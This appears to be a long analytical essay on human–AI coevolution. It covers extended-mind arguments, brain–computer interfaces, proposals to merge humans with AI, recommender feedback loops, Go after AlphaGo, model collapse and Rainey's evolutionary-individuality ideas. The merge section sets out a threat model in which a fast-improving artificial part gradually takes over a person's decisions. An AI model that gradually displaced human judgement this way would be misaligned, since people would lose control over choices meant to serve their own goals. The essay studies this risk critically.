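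The assistant also changes for reasons unrelated to her. Clark and Chalmers describe a Twin Otto whose brain is exactly like Otto's but whose notebook lists the museum on 51st Street. They conclude that he believes the museum is there. By the same reasoning, if the company replaced its model overnight and the new one gave a different answer, the woman would wake up with a different belief, although nothing in her head had changed and nobody had told her anything. Her beliefs would therefore depend partly on how the company trains its models.

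Unlike a notebook, an AI assistant can propose the rest of a sentence while the writer is still deciding what to say. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins the word "midtended" for something between intention and extension, with drawing and writing as its examples. The paper lists unequal generative power and the decline of creative ability among the risks.

Because the company has its own interests, such assistants face an objection that the philosopher Kim Sterelny made before they existed. He argued that signals inside the body come from parts that have evolved to cooperate, whereas notebooks and compasses lie in a shared space where others can tamper with them. Clark answers that the test is how far people actually guard against deception. The notebook works like an inner channel as long as Otto has no reason to double-check it, but it stops being part of his mind if he becomes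 suspicious.

This reply seems weaker for a commercial assistant. Someone who forged entries in Otto's notebook would have to do it secretly, but a company can openly design its assistant to favour its own products or keep users talking. By Clark's test, minds extend furthest in users who never suspect anything. The test may accurately describe how these users think, but it doesn't show whose goals their thinking serves.

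The same idea can also be used against the company. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that when people rely on a system to work through their ideas, the provider's limits on it affect the conditions in which they think. A provider that disrupts this reasoning therefore needs a justification proportionate to what it cuts off, even if the system only supports thought and is not literally part of it. This would give providers something like a duty of care, and would also mean conceding that they control part of how their customers think.

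### Does one joint agent perform better?

Tong's *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reviews sixty years of work on human–AI collaboration and finds that people and AI together often don't outperform the better of the two alone, although one might expect them to if they form joint minds. The main evidence is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experimental studies with 370 measured effects. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decisions such as diagnosis, forecasting and spotting fraud. The combinations did better at creating content, but only about a tenth of the studies covered such tasks.

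Tong sometimes shortens this to the claim that teams do worse than AI alone, which is true only where the AI was the better of the two. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews it was:

| Who judged the reviews | Correct |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% |
| Person with AI | 69% |
| Person alone | 55% |

With the AI's help, people scored 14 percentage points higher than they did alone, but 4 points lower than the AI did alone. If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right about 88 per cent of the time, so a team that always knew which to believe would have scored about 88 per cent, better than either alone. The people in the experiment apparently did not know well enough which to believe. Tong links this problem to an experiment by Green and Chen, in which participants using a risk-assessment program could not judge its accuracy and did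 not rely on it more when it performed better.

These averages may not describe current systems. Margondai and colleagues note that most of the pooled experiments came before the leading language models and often used simple classifiers. The results also varied enormously between experiments.

Tong's remedy is to stop treating the AI as an outside adviser. The review draws on a proposal by Litvinova and colleagues, who distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Someone who receives advice has to deliberate about whether to trust it, and does this badly. In their theory, after long collaboration the AI's suggestions would feel like the person's own intuitions, and the two would form a "unitary human-XAI symbiotic agency" (XAI is AI that can explain its outputs). Tong expects this kind of integration to produce lasting gains.

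The proposal is largely untested, and the review calls for studies that follow people over long periods. The proposal also has a problem that better data might not solve. People who experience the AI's suggestions as their own intuitions no longer decide whether to trust the AI, but its suggestions are just as likely to be wrong as before. In the hotel test, a person who absorbed the AI's judgement completely would score 73 per cent. That is better than 69, but the person could not reach 88, which depends on them sometimes being right when the AI is wrong. Tong cites a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues that describes how people who worked with an AI could lose the knowledge that only they had, without noticing, and become what the study called "borgs".

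Clark and Chalmers say that removing the outside component lowers performance just as removing part of the brain would. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of nineteen experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After the doctors began using AI, they found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the procedures they did without it, 22.4 per cent compared with 28.4 per cent before. However, they saw different kinds of patients in the two periods, and other measures of their performance did not fall significantly. The evidence on earlier tools is mostly reassuring, since reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that calculators improved pupils' skills. Generative AI could have a different effect because it takes over composing as well as arithmetic, but Margondai and colleagues regard this as an open question.

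### Two learners in one interface

A brain–computer interface is the closest physical case, because it connects a person directly to a program that learns. Electrodes on the scalp or in the brain record electrical activity, and a program called a decoder turns the recordings into commands, for example to move a cursor. The two sides typically adapt to each other as follows:

1. The user imagines a movement, such as moving the left hand, while the computer records the signals.
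2. Engineers fit the decoder to predict the intended movement from those signals.
3. The user steers the cursor, sees it drift, and tries imagining the movement differently, which changes the signals.
4. The decoder is now slightly out of date, so the software refits it, often on the assumption that the user was aiming straight at the target.
5. The refitted decoder responds differently to the same signals, and the user adapts again.

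Humans and AI systems respond to each other's responses over many rounds. This process doesn't involve reproduction, so it is coevolution only in the loose sense, but it involves more back-and-forth than the partnership Licklider described.

Suppose a user hits 60 per cent of targets in the first week and 85 per cent in the tenth. To find out whether the user or the decoder improved, researchers could run the first week's decoder on the tenth week's signals. If the old decoder does well, the user has learned to produce clearer signals. If it does badly, the user may still have learned a great deal, but in a way that suits the newer decoder. Some of the gain would then come from how well the user and decoder match, and could not be credited to either alone.

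Researchers can separate the contributions of the brain and the decoder by holding one of them constant. In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Ganguly and Carmena (2009) kept the decoder fixed while monkeys practised moving a cursor with their brain activity. The monkeys became skilled over several days, and the improvement had to come from them because the decoder had not changed. They could also learn to use a second, scrambled decoder without forgetting the first.

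In everyday use, both the person and the machine usually need to learn. In *The Cybathlon BCI Race*, Perdikis and colleagues (2018) trained two men with severe spinal cord injuries for a competition where competitors steered a figure through a computer game by imagining movements. The training aimed to improve the decoder, the user and the game, and the team won the gold medal. The researchers found signs of learning in the men's brain signals as well as in their race times, so better decoding did not fully explain the improvement. The study had only two participants and no comparison group that trained in another way, so it can't show how much training both the users and the system added.

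In the 2025 paper *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee and colleagues recorded signals from the scalps of healthy volunteers and one participant with paralysis. Besides the decoder, they gave users an AI "copilot" that inferred what the person was trying to do and helped them do it. With the copilot, the participant with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times his previous rate. He also used a robotic arm to move blocks to assigned places in about six and a half minutes, a task he could not do without the copilot.

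The 3.9-fold gain came from the user, the decoder and the copilot together, so it doesn't mean that the participant's own signals became 3.9 times better. When the copilot guesses correctly, the cursor goes where he wants, and he may have no way of feeling how much of the movement was his. That would become clear only when he wanted something the copilot did not expect. The study provides little evidence about such cases because the researchers assigned the targets.

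The evidence on how this feels to users comes mainly from interviews. In *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019), Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six people with epilepsy whose implants warned them of coming seizures. Some gained confidence and a stronger sense of control, and one woman felt that she and the device had become one. Another patient found the device deeply distressing and felt less in control. Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020) interviewed users of brain–computer interfaces and found that they saw themselves as active operators of a technology. Such small studies can't establish how common each reaction is, and users may feel in control when they are not.

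The company that made the seizure implant later ran out of money, and the woman who felt she had become one with hers had to have it removed, although she wanted to keep it. If Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, the surgery may have removed part of her mind. Even if they are wrong, she depended, like users of an online assistant, on technology whose future she did not control.

### Merging as a strategy

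Some people in the technology industry want to merge humans with machines so that humans can keep up with AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that people would merge with their machines until the distinction between them disappeared. In his 2024 sequel, he expects tiny devices to link the human brain to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, has argued that people need a much faster connection to computers to avoid being left behind.

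Sam Altman, one of the founders of OpenAI, wrote the best-known short defence of the idea in a 2017 essay, *The Merge*. He thought the merge had already begun, since phones and social media feeds were shaping what people felt and thought. "We are already in the phase of co-evolution," he wrote. He expected conflict between two species that both wanted to be dominant, and thought a merge was probably the best outcome available. He wrote that it might involve electrodes in the brain, or just very close friendship with a chatbot.

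The companies' actual work is much more modest. Neuralink gave its first human patient an implant in January 2024, and by September 2025 twelve people with severe paralysis had one, which they used for tasks such as controlling a computer. In January 2026 Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, announced about $250 million in funding from investors including OpenAI. It intends to connect to the brain with molecules and ultrasound instead of implanted electrodes. This research is at an early stage, and nobody has yet built a device that lets a person think together with an advanced AI system at anything like the speed of thought.

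Even if the technology worked, the part that improved faster might end up running the whole. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A merged person has a biological part and an artificial part.
2. Engineers can improve the artificial part every few months, while the brain stays much the same.
3. The artificial part therefore becomes the better judge of more and more questions.
4. People who let their brains overrule it do worse than those who don't.
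5. So the brain decides less and less, until it has no real influence.

The fourth step in the argument is Samuel Butler's point about competition. Kurzweil accepts much of the argument. He expected the non-biological part of human intelligence to become trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by the end of this century, and he still called the result human. The philosopher Susan Schneider has warned that someone who replaced enough of their brain might die and leave behind a successor who resembled them. Her claim is about survival, so it could be true even if the successor had perfect control over its machinery.

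One reply is that the argument identifies the person with the brain too quickly. The philosopher Keith Butler had objected to Clark and Chalmers that the brain always makes the final decision, so only the brain thinks. Clark answered that perhaps no part of the brain always makes the final decision either, and that even if the frontal lobes did, a person's memories would still be part of that person. On this view, a merged person could let the artificial part decide nearly everything and still be in charge, because the artificial part would be as much theirs as their frontal lobes. This works well for Otto, whose notebook has no goals of its own. It is less convincing if a company trains and updates the artificial part, because the company would then have control over part of the person.

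Another reply is that a system can be more intelligent than a person without having authority over them. An accountant's software calculates far faster than she does, but it doesn't run her firm. Licklider's division of labour, in which people set the goals, might likewise survive inside a merged person. But that person would need to recognise when the artificial part had stopped serving their goals, and people have so far been poor at judging when to trust a program. A closer connection would not obviously improve their judgement, and might leave them fewer chances to check.

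Altman argues for a merge as a way to avoid a conflict between two species. It would do so only if the artificial part's interests came to match the person's. Otherwise the conflict would move inside the person, where it might be harder to notice. In *We will happily disempower ourselves*, Collins relays a complaint that Go players who cheat with AI come to see the program's move as the natural one and never discover how little of the game was theirs. The passage offers no data, but if the complaint is true of even some players, people can lose control to a machine without an implant, and their own impression of being in charge is poor evidence that they haven't.

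## Feedback loops between people and AI models, 2016 to 2026

An AI system can change people's habits without being implanted in them, even if they don't use it directly. Researchers have more data on feedback loops, such as the one between listeners and a music recommender, than on any other form of human–AI coevolution, but most studies cover only part of a loop.

### Lee's case against "digital creationism"

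Edward Ashford Lee, a Berkeley engineer who had built software for about 40 years, argued in a 2020 book against "digital creationism", his term for the belief that every aspect of a technology comes from somebody's deliberate decision. Rorotoko's *The Coevolution* (2020), his own summary of the book, borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain. Breton fishermen copied their boats from other boats. Badly made boats sank after a voyage or two and nobody copied them, so one could say that the sea shaped the design. Lee thinks software engineers likewise supply mutations. Facebook changes its users, who then change Facebook, and he thinks teenagers may have done more than engineers to shape it.

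Lee says digital technology resembles a new form of life, but calling it "living" does not give it agency. In his account, machines have ancestors and some autonomy but no goals of their own. He also plays down engineers' agency. On Rorotoko, he compares his own programs to a bag of groceries he has carried home, because other people did nearly all the work.

His essay *Are We Losing Control?* argues that people cannot lose control because they never had it. This seems too strong, because engineers, unlike the sea, can work out why a boat sank. Lee himself thinks people can "nudge" the process, for example with laws that educate users as well as laws that restrict producers, and nudging is a weak form of control. He also says an engineer's tools affect the result more than all the engineer's deliberate decisions do, but he measures neither effect.

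### How the loop works

Pedreschi and colleagues, a group of 17 authors, want to turn coevolution into something researchers can measure. They concentrate on "recommenders", a term they use broadly enough to include chatbots as well as systems that suggest songs, routes or people to follow. The loop runs as follows:

1. People choose among the songs, products or posts on a platform.
2. The company trains a recommender on a record of those choices.
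3. The recommender suggests what people might like next.
4. The suggestions influence what they choose.
5. The company retrains the recommender on the new choices, and the loop repeats.

From the second round on, the data reflect both people's tastes and the recommender's earlier suggestions. If a listener plays a song the service recommended, the logged play looks much the same as if she had searched for the song herself.

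Librarians and television advertisements also influenced people's choices, but Pedreschi and colleagues argue that AI has strengthened this influence in five ways. Recommenders are present on every online platform, and they tailor suggestions to each user. They record what they suggested and what people then did. Companies can retrain them quickly with little human oversight, and the systems connect enormous numbers of users and products. A newspaper editor who watched the sales figures was already in a feedback loop, but a slower one that gave little information about any one reader.

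Examples of these feedback loops come from social media, online shopping, navigation and text generation. In online shopping, recommendations can increase the variety in each person's choices while reducing the variety across the group. Suppose three listeners each play two artists that nobody else plays, six artists in all. If a recommender then leads all three to play the same four artists, each listener hears four artists instead of two, but the total across the group falls from six to four.

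Navigation services also form a feedback loop with drivers, whose choices change travel times and therefore the services' next recommendations. In 2017, several services sent drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, where traffic became so bad that residents could not get out of their driveways. But a navigation program can respond to a traffic jam without changing its rules, much as a thermostat responds to a cold room. For the program to coevolve with drivers, its developers would also have to change how it chooses routes.

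A loop can also change the data without changing people. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation by Ensign and colleagues in which a program sends police to the districts where it predicts the most crime. Officers report the crimes they find there, and the program uses those reports to send more officers to the same places. Eventually the predictions no longer match the historical pattern of crime, even if nobody commits more crimes. Similarly, an apparent change in people's tastes in a recommender's data may be the recommender's own effect on what gets recorded.

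### What the usual studies can't show

Researchers can study these systems on real platforms or in simulations. Real platforms provide evidence about actual behaviour, but the companies own the data and rarely publish them, so other researchers usually can't repeat the work. Simulations are easy to repeat but depend heavily on their assumptions. For example, a traffic simulation showed that navigation services could increase travel times and emissions once enough drivers used them, but it can't show how many drivers in a real city would follow the advice.

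Controlled studies are the best way to establish cause and effect. In one, Twitter showed some users a personalised timeline and others the posts of accounts they followed, newest first. Personalisation amplified political messages, and it amplified those of mainstream right-wing parties more than those of left-wing ones. The experiment shows that the algorithm affected what people saw, but not how their reactions then changed the algorithm. Observational studies can cover more people, but it is harder to tell whether the recommendations caused the differences they find.

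Few studies model the loop itself. One theoretical study found that a perfectly accurate recommender quickly narrowed users' interests, and that some randomness in users' choices and a larger pool of items slowed the narrowing. Pedreschi and colleagues admit that the data behind such work usually show what people chose but not what the system had recommended, and that researchers don't know how often platforms retrain their models. They therefore call for records of the recommendations, people's reactions and the retraining in every round.

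This is a large gap for a framework built on a continuing loop. It also makes it harder to tell whose behaviour the AI side of the loop represents. Pedreschi and colleagues stress that a few companies own what they call the "means of recommendation" and tune their recommenders for profit, so a change in a recommender may reflect a change in its users or a decision by its owner.

### People who learn a program's bias

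In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a small bias from people into a program and then into other people. They showed 50 participants sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

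The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on the participants' 5,000 answers. It chose "more sad" about 65 per cent of the time. A further test showed that the network had exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. It reproduced a 3-point bias when trained on correct answers with that bias added, but answered "more sad" every time when trained on random answers with the same bias. If the faces reveal nothing about the answer, the best guess is always the more common one.

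Next, 50 new participants judged the faces and saw the network's answer after giving their own. Before working with the network, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. While working with it, they averaged 56.3 per cent and reached 61.4 per cent in the last block of trials. Participants gave these answers before seeing the network's answer to the same faces, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying. A comparison group that saw other people's answers showed no significant change.

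Part of the effect came from labelling the answers as AI. Participants who saw the network's answers but believed a person had given them also became biased, but less so, reaching 55.3 per cent in the last block. Participants who saw human answers labelled as AI reached 54.6 per cent. People changed their answer about 33 per cent of the time when an openly labelled AI disagreed with them, compared with 11 per cent for an openly labelled human.

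People can also learn to be more accurate from a program. In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving from left to right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points. The two algorithms had equal influence by the researchers' measures, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

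The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85 per cent of the images showed white men. After looking at some of these images for 1.5 seconds at a time, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38.2 per cent of the time, up from 32.4 per cent beforehand. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase.

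Glickman and Sharot show influence in both directions, but they tested only one cycle of the feedback loop. They trained the network on one group's answers and had a different group interact with it, but did not train a new network on the second group's answers. If they had, the bias might have grown. It might also have faded, because participants working alone began with a slight bias towards "more sad" and lost it after the first block. The researchers say they don't know how long the learned bias lasts.

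### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go gives researchers a much longer record of human decisions. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Players could soon train with programs stronger than any human.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It used the Go program KataGo to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the move KataGo rated best. The quality of human play changed relatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–2017.

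Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before the strong programs appeared, moves that departed from these sequences scored about 0.61 points lower on the study's quality index than other moves. Afterwards, they scored only about 0.09 points lower.

Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of the improvement. About 60 per cent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99 per cent of games no longer match any previously recorded sequence by move 21.

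A comparison of play before and after 2016 cannot rule out other causes. Players graded by a program similar to the ones they trained with may also score better partly because they have adopted its style. *Computers and chess masters* describes better evidence from South Korea, where some players had no access to the new software during their army service. They did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

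Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined only the first two moves of 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found a smaller change. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but within a few years the rate of change had returned to its level before AlphaGo. Opening diversity was lowest in 2012 and recovered only moderately afterward. Japanese professionals of the early 1930s had changed openings far more radically without computers. The two studies are compatible because players can open a game in a familiar way and still play the next 50 moves better.

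Beheim also shows that one person can have this kind of influence. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticised a popular eighth move. The move had a respectable record of wins, but it disappeared from professional play shortly afterwards. Strong Go programs may now have the influence that a few famous players once had, except that anyone can consult the programs at home.

Human and AI play can become more similar without people copying AI. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that, in a 300-year record of Go matches, the moves of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero match human moves more often in later matches. Most of those players died long before the program existed, so the earlier increase must have another cause, presumably that people were getting better at Go. The steep increase since 2017, however, suggests copying.

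In these studies, AI influences people more than people influence AI. The 2016 version of AlphaGo learned partly from human games and then influenced human players, completing one loop. But professionals who train with self-taught programs like AlphaGo Zero do not affect what those programs learn.

### An exploit against strong Go programs

People later learned to beat some of the strong programs. *Synthetic Counteradaptation*, which an MIT Press journal first published in 2025 and which appeared again in June 2026, presents the history as three steps:

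1. AlphaGo discovers a new strategy, shown in move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol.
2. Lee adapts to AlphaGo's style and wins the fourth game with an unexpected move 78.
3. Researchers at the safety organisation FAR AI train a program to find a weakness in strong Go programs, and teach amateurs to exploit it.

In the third step, the amateurs needed one AI system to find the weakness in another, and they won with a strategy that people had not found on their own.

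The sequence is less clear as evidence of coevolution. Move 78 came in a later game and responded to AlphaGo's general style, so it is hard to say that it answered move 37 in particular. The amateurs in the last step beat other programs years later. Both sides adapted, but the history doesn't show the same two populations repeatedly responding to each other. That would require developers to repair the programs' weakness and players to find a way around the repair. *Synthetic Counteradaptation* doesn't cover those steps, and it describes itself as a thought experiment.

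Go may also be unusual because everyone agrees on who won and historians have kept records for centuries. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls gameplay a rare example of machines' strategies shaping how people solve problems. Its other example is chess, where grandmasters saw only a few examples of ideas that researchers had extracted from an AI system and then applied those ideas.

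### Language as output and training data

Language could in principle produce a tighter feedback loop than Go, because text people write with chatbots can become training data for later chatbots. Pedreschi and colleagues warn that language models may standardise the wording of the text they generate, which is a separate question from whether people begin to talk like chatbots.

Unscripted speech would be the best place to look for a chatbot's influence on how people use words. An article full of words common in a chatbot's output may simply contain paragraphs pasted from the chatbot, and a speaker can read such paragraphs aloud. Suppose a chatbot uses "delve" ten times as often as people did before its release. If "delve" then became more common in ordinary conversation, while synonyms that the chatbot rarely uses did not, it would be reasonable to suspect that the chatbot caused the change.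 Researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as a popular podcast.

Even a convincing result of this kind would show only that chatbots influence how people speak. To show influence in both directions, researchers would need evidence that the new speech habits had entered a later model through its training data. A repeating loop would also require people's speech to change again in response to that model. The first model, moreover, learned the words it uses unusually often from human writing, perhaps because they were common in one profession or country, and then spread them to people who had rarely used them.

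Models can also learn from other models' output. Pedreschi and colleagues call this "autophagy", or self-eating, and cite studies in which language models fine-tuned on generated text lost variety in wording and content. Researchers call severe deterioration of this kind model collapse.

Rare things disappear first because a sample can miss them by chance. Suppose a model learns how often to use each word from a sample of 1,000 words that the previous model wrote, and a rare word makes up one in every thousand words that model writes. The chance that the sample misses the rare word is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the new model never uses the word, and neither does any model that learns only from the new one. Biologists find the same effect in small populations, which can lose a rare gene by chance even if the gene does no harm.

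Fresh human writing can restore lost words. If developers add 1,000 words of it in each round, and people still use a lost word once in every thousand words, that word has about a 63 per cent chance of reappearing each time. Real models train on vastly more text and don't just count words, so these figures don't predict how any particular model will behave. But they show that the damage depends on whether generated text replaces human text or is added to it.

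Repeatedly training models on the output of earlier models is poor evidence of human–AI coevolution, because each model influences the next and people may take no part after the first round. If anything, it suggests that language models still depend on people for variety. AlphaGo Zero could do without human games because the rules of Go determined who had won. Software can similarly check some proofs and computer programs, but there is no comparable test of whether an essay is good.

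Developers also train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Pedreschi and colleagues treat this as a different loop from autophagy, because human judgements shape the next model, whose answers may influence later judgements. To demonstrate influence in both directions, researchers would need to follow the raters as well as the models and show that the answers people read had changed their standards.

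### Two traits that pull on each other

In this invented example, *x* is how many times people hedge a claim, with words like "perhaps", per 1,000 words they write, and *y* is the same figure for a chatbot. Without the chatbot's influence, people would settle at *X* = 20. Without influence from people's current habits, the chatbot would settle at *Y* = 10 because of how its developers train it.

Each trait is pulled towards its own resting point and towards the other trait:

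- change in *x* = *a*(*X* − *x*) + *k*(*y* − *x*)
- change in *y* = *b*(*Y* − *y*) + *m*(*x* − *y*)

Here *a* is how strongly influences such as teachers and old books keep people's writing on its own course, and *k* is how strongly the chatbot influences people's writing. For the chatbot, *b* is how strongly the developers' aims shape it, and *m* is how strongly people's current writing does.

Both traits eventually stop changing. Setting the two changes to zero shows that people have then moved *k*/*a* times the remaining gap, and the chatbot has moved *m*/*b* times the gap. These two movements and the gap must add up to the original difference, so:

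lasting gap = (*X* − *Y*) / (1 + *k*/*a* + *m*/*b*)

| Case | *a* | *k* | *b* | *m* | People move | Chatbot moves | Lasting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Only people respond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| People have little pull of their own | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.16 | 1.64 |

In the last case, people move 8.2 of the 10 points that originally separated them from the chatbot, while the chatbot hardly moves. The two never become identical, however long they influence each other, so an observer could still tell them apart and might wrongly conclude that each had kept to its own course.

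The size of the gap is also little help in judging whether the influence is mutual. The gap is 5 whether people and the chatbot influence each other equally or only people respond. To tell these cases apart, an observer has to know where each side started or where it would have gone without the other.

People move so far in the last case because *a* is small compared with *k*. The chatbot influences them no more strongly than in the first case, but much less pulls them back toward their own habits. If *a* fell to zero, the gap would close and people would end up hedging exactly as often as the chatbot would have without them. Protecting whatever keeps human habits independent of the chatbot could therefore matter as much as limiting the chatbot's influence.

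This model doesn't capture some of what the experiments found. If both traits start at their resting points, neither can move outside the range between those points, but Glickman and Sharot's network learned a 3-point bias from people and exaggerated it to 15 points.

The model also treats *X* as fixed. If children learn to write with chatbots, their teachers and books may eventually reflect chatbot habits too, which would change *X*. Chatbots could then have shaped how people write, even if people would keep writing that way without further chatbot influence.

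## Could humans and AI become one evolutionary individual? Work from 2023 to 2026

The feedback loops between people and AI models do not make the two reproduce together. People who have picked up habits from a chatbot still have children independently of it, and companies train new models whether or not their users have children. Paul Rainey, a biologist who studies microbial evolution at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Plön, Germany, has argued since 2023 that this could change. A person and an AI system might then become a single unit of natural selection, which would be fusion in the strict biological sense.

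### Separate parts and new individuals

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) compares life to a set of Russian dolls. A honeybee colony contains bees, a bee contains cells, a cell contains chromosomes, and a chromosome contains genes. Lewontin's three conditions hold at each level, so selection can act at every level at once. Selection at one level can conflict with selection at another. For example, a cell that ignores the signals to stop dividing leaves more descendants than its neighbours, but the resulting tumour may kill the animal.

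Each level probably began with a transition in individuality, in which independent reproducers became parts of a larger one. Biologists distinguish two kinds. In a fraternal transition, relatives stay together, as when single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms. The cells are nearly identical, so a new group easily resembles the old one, and the puzzle is how the group came to reproduce as a unit. In an egalitarian transition, unrelated partners join. Both can already reproduce, and the puzzle is what keeps them together, so that a new pair resembles its parent pair. "Egalitarian" refers to the partners' separate origins and doesn't mean that they end up equal.

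Some large evolutionary changes alter how living things store and pass on information without creating a new unit of selection. Rainey finds it difficult, though not impossible, to argue that humans are already the product of a transition in individuality. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* similarly suggests that human societies may have gone through major transitions but not transitions in individuality.

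### How a bacterium lost its independence

The best-known egalitarian transition produced the eukaryotic cell, the complex kind found in animals, plants and fungi. It happened well over a billion years ago, so biologists have had to reconstruct it, and they still dispute some of the order. A simplified version runs as follows:

1. Two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, lived close together. Their association was probably loose and may have been hostile.
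2. The archaeon engulfed the bacterium, or the bacterium invaded it. The bacterium's descendants then divided inside the host and passed to the host's daughter cells, so bacteria that harmed their host also harmed their own prospects.
3. Some of the bacteria broke open, and pieces of their DNA ended up in the host's chromosomes.
4. Some of the copied genes began to work there, and the host evolved ways to send the resulting proteins back into the bacteria.
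5. The bacteria's own copies of those genes were now redundant, and mutations could delete them without harm. The bacteria also lost genes that only a free-living cell needs.

The bacterium became the mitochondrion. Human mitochondria have kept 37 genes, of which 13 code for proteins, while the nucleus holds the genes for about a thousand other proteins that mitochondria use. Genes moved mostly from the mitochondria to the nucleus, partly because a cell can survive when one of its many mitochondria bursts but can't survive the loss of its nucleus. *Evolutionary Perspectives on Human-Artificial Intelligence Convergence* describes the current consensus as leaning towards an archaeal origin for the nucleus, and cites the discovery of the Asgard archaea, a group of complex microbes, as support.

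That paper also compares the process to brain–computer interfaces, which it presents as a route to "technological endosymbiosis". The comparison is about physical joining, but inheritance matters more here. The children of a woman with a brain implant would be born without one, though they might well inherit the contents of her phone.

### Rules that would make pairs reproduce

Rainey's 2023 argument starts from a puzzle about how groups began to reproduce. Reproduction is so complicated that one would expect natural selection to have built it, but selection can't act on groups until they reproduce. Rainey proposes that the environment can supply what the group lacks. He calls this ecological scaffolding.

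He imagines a pond in which bacteria need oxygen from the surface. A cell that sticks to a reed can grow into a mat around it. Mats eventually become too heavy and collapse, and a cell from another mat settles on the empty reed. The cells have not evolved to live in groups, but the gaps between the reeds keep the mats apart. Each new mat descends from an old one, so mats have offspring that resemble them. Cells that grow slowly but build a lasting mat can then do better in the long run than fast-growing cells whose mats soon collapse.

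Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tested the idea in an experiment that Rainey reports. They used two strains of a bacterium that differed only in whether they glowed red or green, and filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures, which looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 wells closest to yellow, discarded the rest, and started two new wells from each one they kept, using about 100 cells per new well. The communities stayed yellow over 35 rounds of this selection. When the experimenters chose the 30 wells at random instead, the faster-growing green cells took over every well.

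The two strains had no tendency to stay together. A random sample of 100 cells from an even mixture would typically contain between about 45 and 55 red cells, and the green cells' faster growth would then push the mixture further off balance. The experimenters' choices alone kept the mixture balanced, so the experiment shows only that outside selection works while somebody imposes it. Rainey expects that with continued selection the cells would evolve ways of keeping the balance themselves, for example by sticking to one another. A mathematical model of such communities supports him, because offspring communities in the model continued to resemble their parents even after the modellers removed the outside selection.

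A government could do for people and AI what the experimenters did for red and green cells. Rainey proposes two rules: everybody must have an AI device, and people who have children must copy the contents of their own device to the child's. The child then inherits the parents' genes and an AI shaped by years of a parent's use. Suppose one family's assistant is unusually good at persuading people to see a doctor early. If more of that family's children survive to become parents as a result, both the family's genes and that version of the assistant become more common, and selection has acted on the pair.

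At first, the device would depend on people to copy it, but people could manage without the device. Rainey expects selection on the pair to make people dependent on the device too, until the association no longer needs the rules.

Rainey also asks whether a child should receive its AI from one parent or both. Mitochondria usually come from the mother alone. If a child received them from both parents, the two lines could compete inside its cells, and harmful mutations could spread. He infers that inheritance from one parent would work best for AI as well. But maternal inheritance has a known drawback in biology, because sons don't pass on their mitochondria. In many plants, mitochondrial genes stop the plant making pollen. By the same logic, an assistant that children inherited only from their mothers could evolve to favour daughters.

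One objection is that people have long depended on tools, yet nobody thinks they are merging with hammers. Rainey accepts much of the comparison, since hammers can affect their owners' survival and their design changes in response to use. He thinks AI differs because it learns from its user and responds at once, which could align the two much faster. That might make AI a better partner than a hammer, but either one would become part of a reproducing pair only through the rule of inheritance.

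Rainey thought it very unlikely that human groups could become individuals in a fraternal transition. An authority would have to assign people to groups, forbid them to leave or to have children with outsiders, and split the successful groups in two. He called a version with a single breeding line, like a beehive's, "truly horrific" from the viewpoint of people alive today. His main worry about the AI version was that a state or a religious group could interfere with what parents pass on and bias each new generation's behaviour towards its own ends.

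### Rainey and Hochberg's embedded AI

In September 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, published an opinion piece in the journal PNAS. Bownds (2025) reprints its opening paragraphs in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* Unlike the family devices of 2023, the AI in this piece is a "globally embedded system". It doesn't reproduce, but it spreads through institutions and cultures, learns from people and advises them. Competition and economic pressure, as well as design, could favour systems that persist and coordinate people well.

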